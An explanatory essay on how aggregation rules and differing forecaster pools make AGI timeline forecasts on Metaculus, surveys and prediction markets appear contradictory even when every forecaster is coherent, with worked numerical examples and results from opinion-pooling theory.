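# Why AGI forecasts can contradict each other when every forecaster is consistent: aggregation and differing forecaster pools

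## Contradictory AGI forecasts and what it means for forecasts to be coherent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary a good deal. Most of the arrival dates people cite come from aggregates, which are single numbers or distributions computed from many people's forecasts. These forecasts come from expert surveys, prediction markets, and platforms that collect predictions from volunteers. The same platform often runs several related questions about AGI, and the aggregate answers sometimes seem to contradict each other.

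Many of the examples come from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that anyone can join. Participants submit predictions, the site combines them into a consensus forecast, and a scoring system rewards accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Metaculus calls the consensus forecast the Community Prediction. Its best-known AGI forecasts come from two date questions, which forecasters answer with a probability distribution over when an event will happen. The weak AGI question is about the first "weakly general" AI system, and the general AI question is about a "general" one, which must meet a higher standard.

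### The 57 months and the 26 months

The post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* on the discussion forum LessWrong compared these two questions with a third. At the time, the forecast was 14 April 2026 for the weak AGI question and 26 January 2031 for the general AI question, about 57 months later. The third question, casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), was a gap question, which asks how much time will pass between two events. Its Community Prediction was 25.82 months, less than half the gap between the two forecast dates.

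The three questions are not all about the same event. To count as weakly general, a system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize. It must score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play. The general AI question instead requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, achieve high scores on a broad set of academic questions and on interview-level programming problems, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

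The gap question's title, though, refers to the first *superintelligent* AI. The LessWrong poster confirmed that its end point used the same definition as the general AI question, but could not tell which definition of weak AGI started the clock. If "superintelligent" did mean something beyond general AI, the puzzle would get worse, because a system that has to do more cannot arrive sooner, so the gap should be longer than 57 months. Mismatched definitions could also reduce the discrepancy. A stricter definition of weak AGI would start the clock later, and a superintelligence that never had to build a model car could come before "general AI" in Metaculus' sense. The choice of end point does seem to matter to forecasters. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), an older gap question that ends at a "superintelligent oracle", stood at 22.4 months in late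 October 2025, when the casens question stood at 32.6.

People in the comments offered four explanations:

- Metaculus has too few forecasters, with too little motivation, to find and remove every contradiction. The commenter called these "arbitrage opportunities", borrowing the market term for profiting from prices that disagree. (Metaculus forecasters earn scores rather than trading with each other, so the term is a loose fit.)
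- Different people answer the different questions, and they have different ideas about AI. Some may not know that the other questions exist.
- Forecasters forget to update. Someone who changes their mind and revises only one of two linked forecasts leaves a contradiction on the site that they never believed.
- Medians do not subtract. Even if the same people answered all three questions, and each of them was consistent, the median gap would not have to equal the difference between the median dates.

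The mismatch appeared again in late October 2025 on the page for the weak AGI question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which also showed the two related questions. Some time after mid-May 2026, the difference between two of the values Metaculus listed still did not equal the third, though it was closer.

| | Weak AGI question | General AI question | Months between them | Gap question |
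|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 | about 57 | 25.82 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | about 68 | 32.8 |
| After mid-May 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | about 38 | 28.1 |

Most of the narrowing between the last two rows came from the general AI question, whose date moved earlier by about two and a half years. The forecast for the gap question changed by less than five months.

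Someone noticed the same thing on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the discussion of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a post about the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The forecasts on the two date questions were 11 years apart, while superintelligence was forecast to follow the first AGI by about 10 months. A commenter replied that Metaculus' answers were inconsistent, and had stayed that way even though people had pointed it out at least twice before. Whether "inconsistent" is the right word depends on what makes forecasts consistent and on who made them.

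### Distributions over dates, and their medians

A forecaster answering a date question divides 100% of probability among the dates in the question's range, later dates, and the possibility that the event never happens. The cumulative probability, F(*t*), is the total probability on all dates up to and including *t*, which is the chance that the event has happened by *t*. F cannot fall as *t* moves later. The median is the date at which F reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%.

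In the 2026 figures for the general AI question, the median was 8 November 2030 and the quartiles were 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The median means only that the aggregate forecast gives even odds of AGI arriving before or after that date, though headlines tend to report it as "Metaculus predicts AGI in November 2030". The distribution is also lopsided, with the lower quartile about two and a half years before the median and the upper quartile almost six years after it.

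With a long tail like that, the median and the mean (the average weighted by probability) can be far apart. At one point, when it had 320 forecasters, Metaculus' gap question had a median of 29.87 months, quartiles of 8.15 and 120 months, and 12.1% of its probability on gaps of more than 600 months, or 50 years. Those figures are enough for a lower bound on the mean. Place every piece of probability at the shortest gap it could stand for:

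0.25 × 8.15 + 0.25 × 29.87 + 0.129 × 120 + 0.121 × 600 ≈ 98 months

Even if the lowest quarter counts as zero, the mean gap is at least eight years, while the median is 29.9 months, or about two and a half years. A reader who takes 29.9 months as the average delay, rather than the typical one, will underestimate the average by more than five years.

### Coherence for one forecaster

A set of forecasts is coherent if all of them could come from one probability distribution. This means a forecaster could list complete scenarios, give each a probability so that the total is 100%, and calculate every forecast from those probabilities. If no such list exists, the forecasts are incoherent, and at least one of them has to change.

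Coherence is a low bar. A person can be coherent and badly wrong, and two people can both be coherent while disagreeing about everything.

Take an imaginary forecaster who sees only three ways things could go:

| Probability | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap | Who builds general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year | a company |
| 40% | 2028 | 2034 | 6 years | a government |
| 30% | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year | a company |

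The forecaster can use this table to answer any question about these events, and the answers will be coherent. Five relations between AGI questions follow from the definition, and the table satisfies all of them.

**Ordering.** A milestone cannot come before another that it requires, so the required milestone must be at least as likely to have happened by any given date. For example, the general AI question requires a system that can assemble the model Ferrari, so the first AI able to assemble that car cannot arrive later than general AI. The weak and general AI questions are not strictly related in this way. The SAT and Montezuma's Revenge are only on the weak list, so a system could in principle qualify as general without anyone showing that it was weakly general. Nearly everyone expects weak AGI first, and the table has it first in every row, but a forecaster who gave some probability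 to the reverse order would be unusual rather than incoherent. The same logic applies to yes-or-no questions. Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) will happen before AGI, and a 4.5% chance that it will have happened by five years after AGI. These forecasts meet the requirement that the second probability be at least as large as the first.

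**A forecaster's answers to a date question and a by-date question must agree.** A by-date question asks whether something will happen before a stated date, and its answer must equal the forecaster's cumulative probability at that date. The forecaster in the table gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, so they must also answer 30% to "Will general AI arrive before 2030?" If a forecaster's lower quartile for general AI is 26 March 2028, they must answer 25% to a by-date question with that deadline.

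In every scenario, the gap is the date of the later event minus the date of the earlier one, but the median gap need not equal the difference between the median dates. In the table, the median is 2028 for weak AGI and 2031 for general AI, three years apart. Yet the gap is one year with 60% probability, so the median gap is one year. A forecaster can give all three medians without contradiction, so the LessWrong commenter's point about medians holds even for a single forecaster. The difference between the mean dates, 2031.3 minus 2028.3, is 3.0 years, which does equal the mean of the gap column.

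If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities must sum to 100%. The table gives a 60% chance that a company builds general AI first and a 40% chance that a government does. In 2026, Metaculus showed an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it would be part of a government project. If those outcomes exclude each other, 2% is left for universities, nonprofits and everyone else. But the two outcomes could overlap, since a company's laboratory could work inside a government project, and then their probabilities could add up to more than 100% and still be coherent.

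The **chain rule** is that the probability of two things both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, or P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasts put the existential risk from AGI (the risk of extinction or some comparably permanent disaster) at 40% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029 and 29% if it arrives in 2030–2039. Suppose the forecaster in the table accepts both figures and applies them to general AI. The forecaster's dates give 30% to the earlier period and 70% to the later one, so the overall risk has to be 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.29, or about 32%. It would be incoherent to accept those inputs and forecast 10%.

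This reasoning holds only if the questions describe the same events. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. That is far below the 29% and 40% figures, but an existential catastrophe need not mean extinction and could take longer than five years, so the two questions can have very different answers. A forecaster who gave all of these forecasts would need to explain the tension between them, but the numbers don't violate any relation on the list.

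### A crowd is not a person

A coherent forecaster's beliefs must satisfy the five relations. The Community Predictions for the weak AGI question, the general AI question and the gap question need not satisfy them, because Metaculus computes each prediction from the forecasts on that question alone.

Two forecasters can produce contradictory forecasts even if each is coherent. Ann is sure that weak AGI will come in 2027 and general AI in 2033, six years later. Bo is sure that they will come in 2027 and 2028, one year apart. If Ann answers only the two date questions and Bo answers only the gap question, the site will show dates of 2027 and 2033 but a gap of one year, a combination that neither of them believes.

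This could happen with the real questions, because their forecaster pools differ. In the 2026 figures, about 1,800 people had forecast on the weak AGI question and about 1,900 on the general AI question, but only 357 on the gap question. Even if all 357 had also answered the weak AGI question, about 1,400 of the people who forecast the weak AGI date would not have forecast the gap.

An aggregation artifact is a contradiction between aggregate forecasts that appears even though each individual's forecasts are coherent. The contradiction between 57 months and 25.82 months could be one. It could also come from hundreds of people contradicting themselves because they never compared their own answers, or from both. The three displayed numbers can't distinguish between these explanations.

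## How platforms, surveys and markets turn many forecasts into one number

An aggregate forecast depends on both the individual forecasts and the rule for combining them. If a forecasting platform, a survey team and a betting market all received the same five answers, the published figure could be 20%, 24%, 32% or 40%. Two AGI forecasts can therefore disagree because different rules produced them, even if the same people answered both questions.

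### Five forecasters and four rules

Suppose five people answer the date question for general AI, and these are their cumulative probabilities:

| | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 | Before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 2% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Dan | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Eva | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Finn | 40% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Gus | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

All five forecasters are coherent, so the first column also gives their answers to the by-date question "Will general AI arrive before 2030?" In the formulas below, *p*ᵢ is forecaster *i*'s probability and *w*ᵢ is their weight. The weights add up to 1, so equal weights would each be 1/5.

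The median is the middle forecast, Eva's 20%. The weighted median is the forecast at which the running total of weights, added from the lowest forecast to the highest, reaches one half. If Gus had 40% of the weight and the others 15% each, the running total would be 45% at Eva's forecast and 60% at Finn's, so the weighted median would be Finn's 40%.

The mean of the probabilities is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

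With equal weights, the average is (2 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 90) / 5 = 32.4%. Gus's 90% forecast contributes 18 of those percentage points.

The geometric mean of odds takes a detour. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The rule multiplies everyone's odds together, each raised to the power of its weight, and converts the result back to a probability:

*O* = (*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁))^*w*₁ × … × (*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ))^*w*ₙ, and then *p* = *O*/(1 + *O*)

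The five forecasters' odds are 0.020, 0.111, 0.25, 0.667 and 9. Their product is about 0.0034, and its fifth root is 0.321. Converting those odds to a probability gives 0.321/1.321, or 24.3%.

Extreme forecasts affect the results of these rules very differently. Suppose Cleo lowers her forecast from 2% to 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus allows on a yes-or-no question, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The median stays at 20% and the mean falls only from 32.4% to 32.0%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 24.3% to 14.9%. If Cleo could enter 0%, the geometric mean of odds would give 0% whatever the other four forecast.

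The geometric mean's sensitivity to small probabilities is useful if Cleo has strong evidence, because a rule that gives nearly the same result for 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000 ignores most of that evidence. But if she typed a tiny number without much thought, the geometric mean lets one careless person move the group's forecast.

A better argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose some news should double everyone's odds. The geometric mean of the five forecasts rises from 24.3% to 39.1% in either order. With the mean of probabilities, updating the pooled forecast gives 48.9%, while pooling the updated forecasts gives 41.5%.

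The fourth rule, the mixture, applies to whole distributions. It averages the cumulative probabilities at every date *t*:

*F*(*t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(*t*)

With equal weights, the mixture of the five distributions gives 32.4% before 2030, 51.0% before 2035, 64.6% before 2040 and 78.8% before 2050. It is the distribution you would get by choosing one of the five people at random and adopting that person's beliefs. A mixture can therefore be wide because the individuals are unsure, because they disagree, or for both reasons. If one person is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2050, their mixture gives 50% to each of those years and 0% to 2040, their average.

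### What an average leaves out

Averages have another problem, which arises even with a single question. Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that nobody reasoning correctly from some body of evidence would arrive at a weighted average of differing forecasts, even when each individual forecast could be reached that way.

Someone tosses two fair coins, and an event then happens with 90% probability if both land heads, 50% if they differ, and 10% if both land tails. Ann sees only the first coin and Bo only the second. Each should say 70% on seeing heads and 30% on seeing tails. Over many rounds, their forecasts will match how often the event happens. For example, it happens in 70% of the rounds where Ann says 70%. But when both say 70%, both coins landed heads, so the true probability is 90%. The average, the median and the geometric mean of odds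 are all still 70%, because each rule returns 70% when everyone says 70%.

Satopää and Ungar's remedy is to extremize the average forecast, which means moving it further from the long-run average. In the coin example, the long-run average is 50%, and doubling the distance from it turns 70% into 90% and 30% into 10%, which are the correct forecasts. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If Ann and Bo had both seen the same coin, 70% would have been correct and extremizing would have made it worse. People who forecast AGI read many of the same papers and news stories, and nobody has a good measure of how much information they share.

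### How Metaculus computes the Community Prediction

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question on Metaculus with a single probability. For a date question, Metaculus's programming interface takes each forecaster's distribution as a list of cumulative probabilities, 201 by default. The cumulative probability cannot rise by more than 20 percentage points from one value to the next, so nobody can enter complete certainty about a single date.

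Metaculus then goes through these steps for each question:

1. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person and drops any that people have withdrawn. By default, a forecast also expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner renews it.
2. It numbers the remaining forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight.
3. It combines the weighted forecasts.

Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction unless the question page is marked as including them. It also hides the Community Prediction for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. After that, forecasters can see it before they answer, so their forecasts are not independent.

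In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20% on a yes-or-no question, and the Community Prediction is 60%. That is the median; the mean would be 53.3%. When Bailey withdraws, the figure drops to 50%, although neither of the remaining forecasters has changed their mind. (The example seems to leave out the recency weights, which would pull the 50% towards Cedar, who forecast more recently than Alex.)

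For yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus Community Prediction is a median weighted by recency. The FAQ describes it this way, and Metaculus calls it a "time-weighted median" when explaining its scores. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about picking small groups of strong forecasters for yes-or-no questions, also describes it as a recency-weighted median.

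Metaculus's method is less clear for date questions, because "median" could mean several things when each forecast is a curve. Metaculus could take the median of the five forecasters' median dates, or the median of their cumulative probabilities at each date, which here would reproduce Eva's row of the table. It could also be using "median" loosely to mean the median date of a mixture.

The best-supported reading is that Metaculus combines forecasts using a weighted median of probabilities for yes-or-no questions and a weighted mixture of distributions for date questions. An older version of its FAQ gave these rules for yes-or-no and numeric questions, and date questions take the same kind of forecast as numeric ones, with dates along the axis instead of numbers. The current FAQ no longer spells this out, but it says that for groups of questions Metaculus displays "a median or a weighted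 aggregate of the forecasts on each subquestion, respectively", and "respectively" makes sense only if different kinds of question get different rules. The evidence for the date rule is still mostly the older wording. Metaculus has published the code for its website, and anyone who needs certainty about a particular date can check it there.

Under this reading, the five forecasters' by-date question would show a 20% chance of general AI before 2030, while their date question would show 32.4%, even though each forecaster gave the same probability on both. If Metaculus instead took the median at each date, both questions would show 20%. It would be hard to tell from the headline date which rule was in use, because the mixture reaches 50% in late 2034 and Eva's curve reaches it at the start of 2035.

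Metaculus also lets question writers put related questions on one page as a question group, such as "Will X happen by 2025? By 2026? By 2027?" The shared page helps forecasters notice when their own answers conflict. But they can skip any subquestion, and Metaculus aggregates each one separately, so the displayed probabilities need not sum to 100% even if only one outcome in the group can happen. A multiple-choice question instead requires each forecaster to divide 100% among all the options.

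Older articles may quote a second figure from the site, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a model to give better forecasters more weight. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

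### Panels and surveys

Small groups of forecasters can choose their own rule for combining forecasts. In 2022 Samotsvety, a group whose members mostly had strong forecasting records, published AI forecasts from eleven members. For each question it dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds from the other nine. Individual estimates of the chance of AGI within 20 years ranged from 10% to 70%, and the aggregate was 32%.

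For Cleo and the others, this method drops 2% and 90% and gives 20.9%, close to the median. It prevents one extreme answer at each end from distorting the geometric mean. It can also change whose forecasts are included from one question to the next, even when the same eleven people answer every question. Someone with an extreme view on when AGI will arrive may have an ordinary view on whether it will be dangerous, so only their forecast about danger would be included.

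The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts, instead reported two medians in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), one for experts and one for superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. It didn't average the two groups together, so readers can at least see when they disagree.

The institute's dates also assumed that the AI milestone in question would arrive this century, which can make a median much earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to arrival by 2050, 30% to arrival between 2051 and 2100, and 30% to later or never. Without that assumption, their median falls after 2050. If they assume arrival by 2100, the probability of arrival by 2050 rises to 40/70, or 57%, and the median moves to before 2050. The two medians don't contradict each other, because both come from the same beliefs about AI.

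Large academic surveys often use mixtures. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2018) asked machine learning researchers either for the years by which they gave a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, or for its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 50 years. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The aggregate therefore includes assumptions about what each respondent would have said between and beyond those three points. The median date of the averaged curve is a different statistic from the median of the dates that respondents gave, although either could appear in a headline as "the median forecast".

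### What a market price adds up

Metaculus distinguishes itself from prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares instead of stating probabilities. A typical Yes share pays $1 if the event happens, and a No share pays $1 if it does not. If Yes costs 40 cents and No costs 60 cents, people usually read the Yes price as a 40% chance. But that price results from bets of different sizes, and no trader has to believe the chance is 40%.

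The economist Charles Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what such a price says about the traders' beliefs. His traders are risk-neutral, which means they care only about their expected winnings, and they all have the same budget. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price suggests spends the whole budget on Yes, and anyone who thinks it is less likely spends it all on No. Call the price π and the share of traders who buy Yes *s*. A dollar buys 1/π Yes shares or 1/(1 − π) No shares, and since every Yes share needs a matching No share,

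*s*/π = (1 − *s*)/(1 − π), which gives *s* = π

In this model, the price equals the share of traders who believe the probability is higher than the price. A price of 40 cents means that 40% of the money is on Yes. Readers can infer little from it about how confident the Yes buyers are, because a trader who puts the probability at 41% bets exactly as much as one who puts it at 99%.

If Cleo, Dan, Eva, Finn and Gus traded under Manski's assumptions, the price for general AI before 2030 would be 40 cents, although their mean belief is only 32.4%. Cleo, Dan and Eva would buy No, and Gus would buy Yes. Finn believes exactly 40%, so he is indifferent, and the market balances if he buys Yes too. An observer who knew only the price, π, could work out only that the mean belief lies between π² and 2π − π², or between 16% and 64%. The mean would be near 16% if the Yes buyers were barely above 40% and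 everyone else were at zero, and near 64% if the Yes buyers were certain and everyone else were barely below 40%.

This matters for linked questions because prices can contradict each other when no trader does. Take three separate markets on whether a company, a government or someone else will build the first AGI, and suppose that exactly one of them must. A third of the traders hold each of these sets of beliefs:

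| | Company | Government | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second group | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Third group | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean belief | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Price in Manski's model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Every row of beliefs adds up to 1, but the prices add up to 1.2. In the company market, one third of traders put the probability above 0.4, so a price above 0.4 can't last because too little money would be on Yes. Two thirds put it at 0.4 or higher, so at any price below 0.4 too much money would be on Yes. The other two markets work the same way.

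Manski's result depends heavily on traders who bet everything on any small difference. Real people are usually more cautious. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of risk-averse traders. If a trader's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth, then someone with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys

*y*(*q* − π) / (π(1 − π))

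Under the kind of risk aversion assumed here, traders buy Yes shares if their belief is above the price and bet on No if it is below. The further their belief is from the price, the more they bet. Purchases on the two sides balance when the price equals the wealth-weighted mean belief. The three prices above would then each be one third and would add up to 1. For other kinds of risk aversion, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices are usually close to mean beliefs, though sometimes biased.

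The price in a market with such traders is therefore close to the average of their probabilities, weighted by how much money each trader has. Among the five forecasters, the price would be 32.4 cents if they were equally rich. If Gus owned half the money and the others an eighth each, it would be 54 cents.

Even under Manski's assumptions, a sum of 1.2 should attract traders who don't care about AGI. A trader could buy No in all three markets for 3 × $0.60 = $1.80. Two of the three outcomes won't happen, so two No shares would pay out a total of $2.00. The trader would make 20 cents, or 11%, whoever builds AGI. As more people made this trade, the prices would move back towards a sum of 1.

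But the trader gets the profit only when the markets resolve, which may take years for AGI. Over ten years, 11% is about 1.1% a year, while a bond paying 4% a year would turn the same $1.80 into about $2.66. Even before fees, the trade earns less than the bond if the markets take longer than about two years and eight months to resolve. A 2% fee on payouts would take 4 cents of the 20-cent profit. The trader also has to trust that the exchange will still exist and that all three markets will use the same definition of AGI. If one market resolves Yes for a company and another resolves Yes for a government because of the same system, only one No share pays out and the supposedly riskless trade loses money. An exchange can make the trade more attractive by releasing the trader's money early, on the grounds that the three No shares together are certain to pay $2.

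Metaculus forecasters don't trade, so they cannot profit in this way when two Community Predictions conflict. They also have reason not to exaggerate their own forecasts to make the Community Predictions consistent, because Metaculus's scoring rules give people their best expected score when they enter what they actually believe.

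## Which logical relations survive a median or an average

If the same coherent people answer every question, and each person's weight stays the same across questions, some contradictions between aggregates become impossible. Others can still occur, depending on the rule that combines the forecasts. This section covers only relations between probabilities, because gaps between dates involve further complications.

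### Ordering survives every rule

If milestone A requires milestone B, every coherent forecaster gives A a probability no higher than B's, so *a*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are forecaster *i*'s probabilities for A and B.

With the mean, the aggregate for B minus the aggregate for A is

*w*₁(*b*₁ − *a*₁) + *w*₂(*b*₂ − *a*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*b*ₙ − *a*ₙ)

No term in this sum is negative, so the aggregate for B is at least as high as the aggregate for A.

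If every forecaster gives B at least as high a probability as A, pooling their forecasts by the geometric mean of odds preserves that order. Odds rise with probability, so each factor in B's product is at least as large as the same person's factor in A's product, and converting the results back to probabilities doesn't change their order.

The median needs more care because the person with the middle forecast for A may not have the middle forecast for B. If the number of people is odd and the median for A is *m*, more than half of them gave A a probability of at least *m*. Those same people gave B at least *m*, so B's median cannot be lower than *m*. The same argument works for any other rank, such as the second-lowest forecast. It therefore covers the two middle forecasts when the number of people is even, and Samotsvety's method of dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before pooling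 the rest.

So if a site shows general AI as more likely by 2035 than a milestone it requires, taking a median or an average can't be the only cause. Either some forecasters gave inconsistent probabilities, or the two aggregates combine different forecasters or weight them differently.

A later deadline is guaranteed to get at least as high a probability as an earlier one only if both questions use the same aggregation rule. Metaculus probably uses a mixture for date questions and a median for yes-or-no ones, so Cleo and the other four forecasters would show 32.4% for general AI before 2030 on the date question. If their probabilities rise steadily between 2030 and 2035, the yes-or-no question for 2031 would show the median, Eva's 26%. The later deadline would then have the lower probability, although all five forecasters are coherent.

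### Sums fail under the median

Yes and No cause no trouble. If the median for Yes is 20%, the median for No is 80%, and the other two rules are just as well behaved. The problem starts with three outcomes. Hana, Ivo and Jun divide their probability among three periods in which general AI might arrive:

| | Before 2030 | 2030–2039 | 2040 or later, or never | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
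| Ivo | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Jun | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.86 |
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

Each period has one forecaster who gives it a probability of 0.7, and the median would be the same if that forecaster had said 0.3. Because this happens in all three periods, the medians add up to 60% instead of 100%.

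Median probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes can also add up to more than 1. In the earlier market example, three groups of traders disagreed about whether a company, a government or someone else would build the first AGI. The median belief was 0.4 for each outcome, for a total of 1.2.

How bad can it get? At the low end the sum can be zero, for example if three people are each certain of a different period. The upper limit for three outcomes follows from the fact that any two majorities share at least one member. With an odd number of people and medians *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, more than half of the people give the first outcome at least *m*₁, and more than half give the second at least *m*₂. Somebody belongs to both groups. That person is coherent, so *m*₁ + *m*₂ ≤ 1. The same holds for the other two pairs, and adding the three inequalities gives

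2(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃) ≤ 3

The medians therefore sum to at most 1.5. Three people with forecasts of (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) reach that limit.

With more outcomes, the sum of the medians can be higher, but it is always less than 2. At least (*n* + 1)/2 of the *n* people give outcome *j* a probability at or above its median, *m*ⱼ, so together they place at least *m*ⱼ(*n* + 1)/2 on it. Each person has one unit of probability to place, so the group has *n* units, and the medians sum to at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1). For five people the maximum is 1.67. They reach it if there are five outcomes arranged in a circle and each person gives one third to each outcome in a different run of three.

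These limits matter for Metaculus's 87% for a company and 11% for a government. If the figures are medians from separate yes-or-no questions, subtracting them from 100% may not give the median for "someone else". Even if the three outcomes exclude each other and every forecaster is coherent, that median could be anything from 0% to 13%.

The geometric mean of odds can only err in one direction. Write *g*(A) for the geometric mean of everyone's probabilities for outcome A. The pooled probability of A is then *g*(A) / (*g*(A) + *g*(not A)). Each person's probability for "not A" is the sum of their probabilities for B and C, and a geometric mean of sums is never smaller than the sum of the geometric means. So *g*(not A) is at least *g*(B) + *g*(C), and the pooled probability of A is at most

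*g*(A) / (*g*(A) + *g*(B) + *g*(C))

B and C have matching upper limits, and the three limits add up to exactly 1, so this rule cannot produce a total above 100% if the forecasters are coherent. It can produce a total far below 100%. For example, if three people each give 99.8% to a different outcome and 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus allows, to each of the other two, the total is only 22%.

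### The chain rule fails even under the mean

Suppose three people forecast whether general AI will arrive before 2035 (A), whether a government will build it if it arrives by then (B given A), and whether both will happen.

| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Lev | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mia | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
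| Geometric mean of odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.129 |

Each person's third answer is the product of their first two. The product of the first two aggregates is 0.25, but none of the aggregation rules gives 0.25 for the third answer.

For the mean, the error is the covariance between the two sets of answers, which measures how far they rise and fall together across people. The average of the products equals the product of the averages plus this covariance. Here the covariance is −0.107, because the forecasters who think early AGI is likely also think a government is unlikely to build it. If Kim had answered 0.9 to both questions and Mia 0.1 to both, the average joint probability would have been 0.357, well above the product of the averages, 0.25.

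Anyone who multiplies an average forecast for AGI's arrival by an average forecast of the danger if it arrives assumes that the two opinions are uncorrelated. If people who expect AGI soon also tend to expect it to be dangerous, the result will be lower than if each forecaster's two numbers were multiplied first and then averaged.

The mean implies a conditional probability that fits the other two figures, 0.143/0.5, or 28.7%. To get this from the forecasters' conditional answers, one would have to weight each answer by how likely that person thought A was, so Kim would have 60% of the weight, Lev 33% and Mia 7%. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) defend this kind of reweighting with an example in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, Fang thinks she probably lost, and the newspaper reports that she won. Daniel made the better forecast,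 so it seems reasonable to trust him more about today's race. But a platform that averages the conditional question separately, with everyone's usual weight, will show 50% instead.

It takes very little disagreement to cause the problem. For two people with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the error is

*w*(1 − *w*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*c*₁ − *c*₂)

where *a* is a person's probability for A and *c* is their probability for B given A. This is zero only if one person has all the weight, or they agree about A, or they agree about B given A. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute the equivalent result about updating to Albert Madansky, who proved it in 1964.

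Averaging can also fail to preserve independence. Suppose the same numbers, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, are now Kim's, Lev's and Mia's probabilities for an event B that each of them considers independent of A. Their average joint probability is still 0.143 rather than 0.25, the product of the two averages, so A and B are not independent in the aggregate. Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a serious objection to averaging, because a group that bets on such aggregates can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, however, see little reason to preserve an agreement about independence that is accidental and doesn't reflect any insight into what causes what. That seems right for a published forecast, which nobody has to use as a betting policy, but the loss of independence is still a reason not to multiply two averages.

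### Why a better formula would not help

It would be natural to look for a cleverer rule that resists outliers like the median and still gets sums right. If the platform goes on aggregating each question separately, no such rule exists. Aczél and Wagner proved this in 1980 and McConway in 1981. As Dietrich and List state the theorem, it has these conditions:

- There are at least three possible ways things could turn out, and the rule covers every event that can be built from them.
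- The rule accepts any coherent forecasts and always returns coherent ones.
- The aggregate for each event depends only on people's probabilities for that event.
- If everyone agrees about everything, the aggregate agrees with them.

Only weighted means satisfy all four, and each person's weight has to be the same for every event. That rules out giving an engineer more weight on technical questions and an economist more weight on economic ones. Giving one person all the weight is still allowed, though few would want that.

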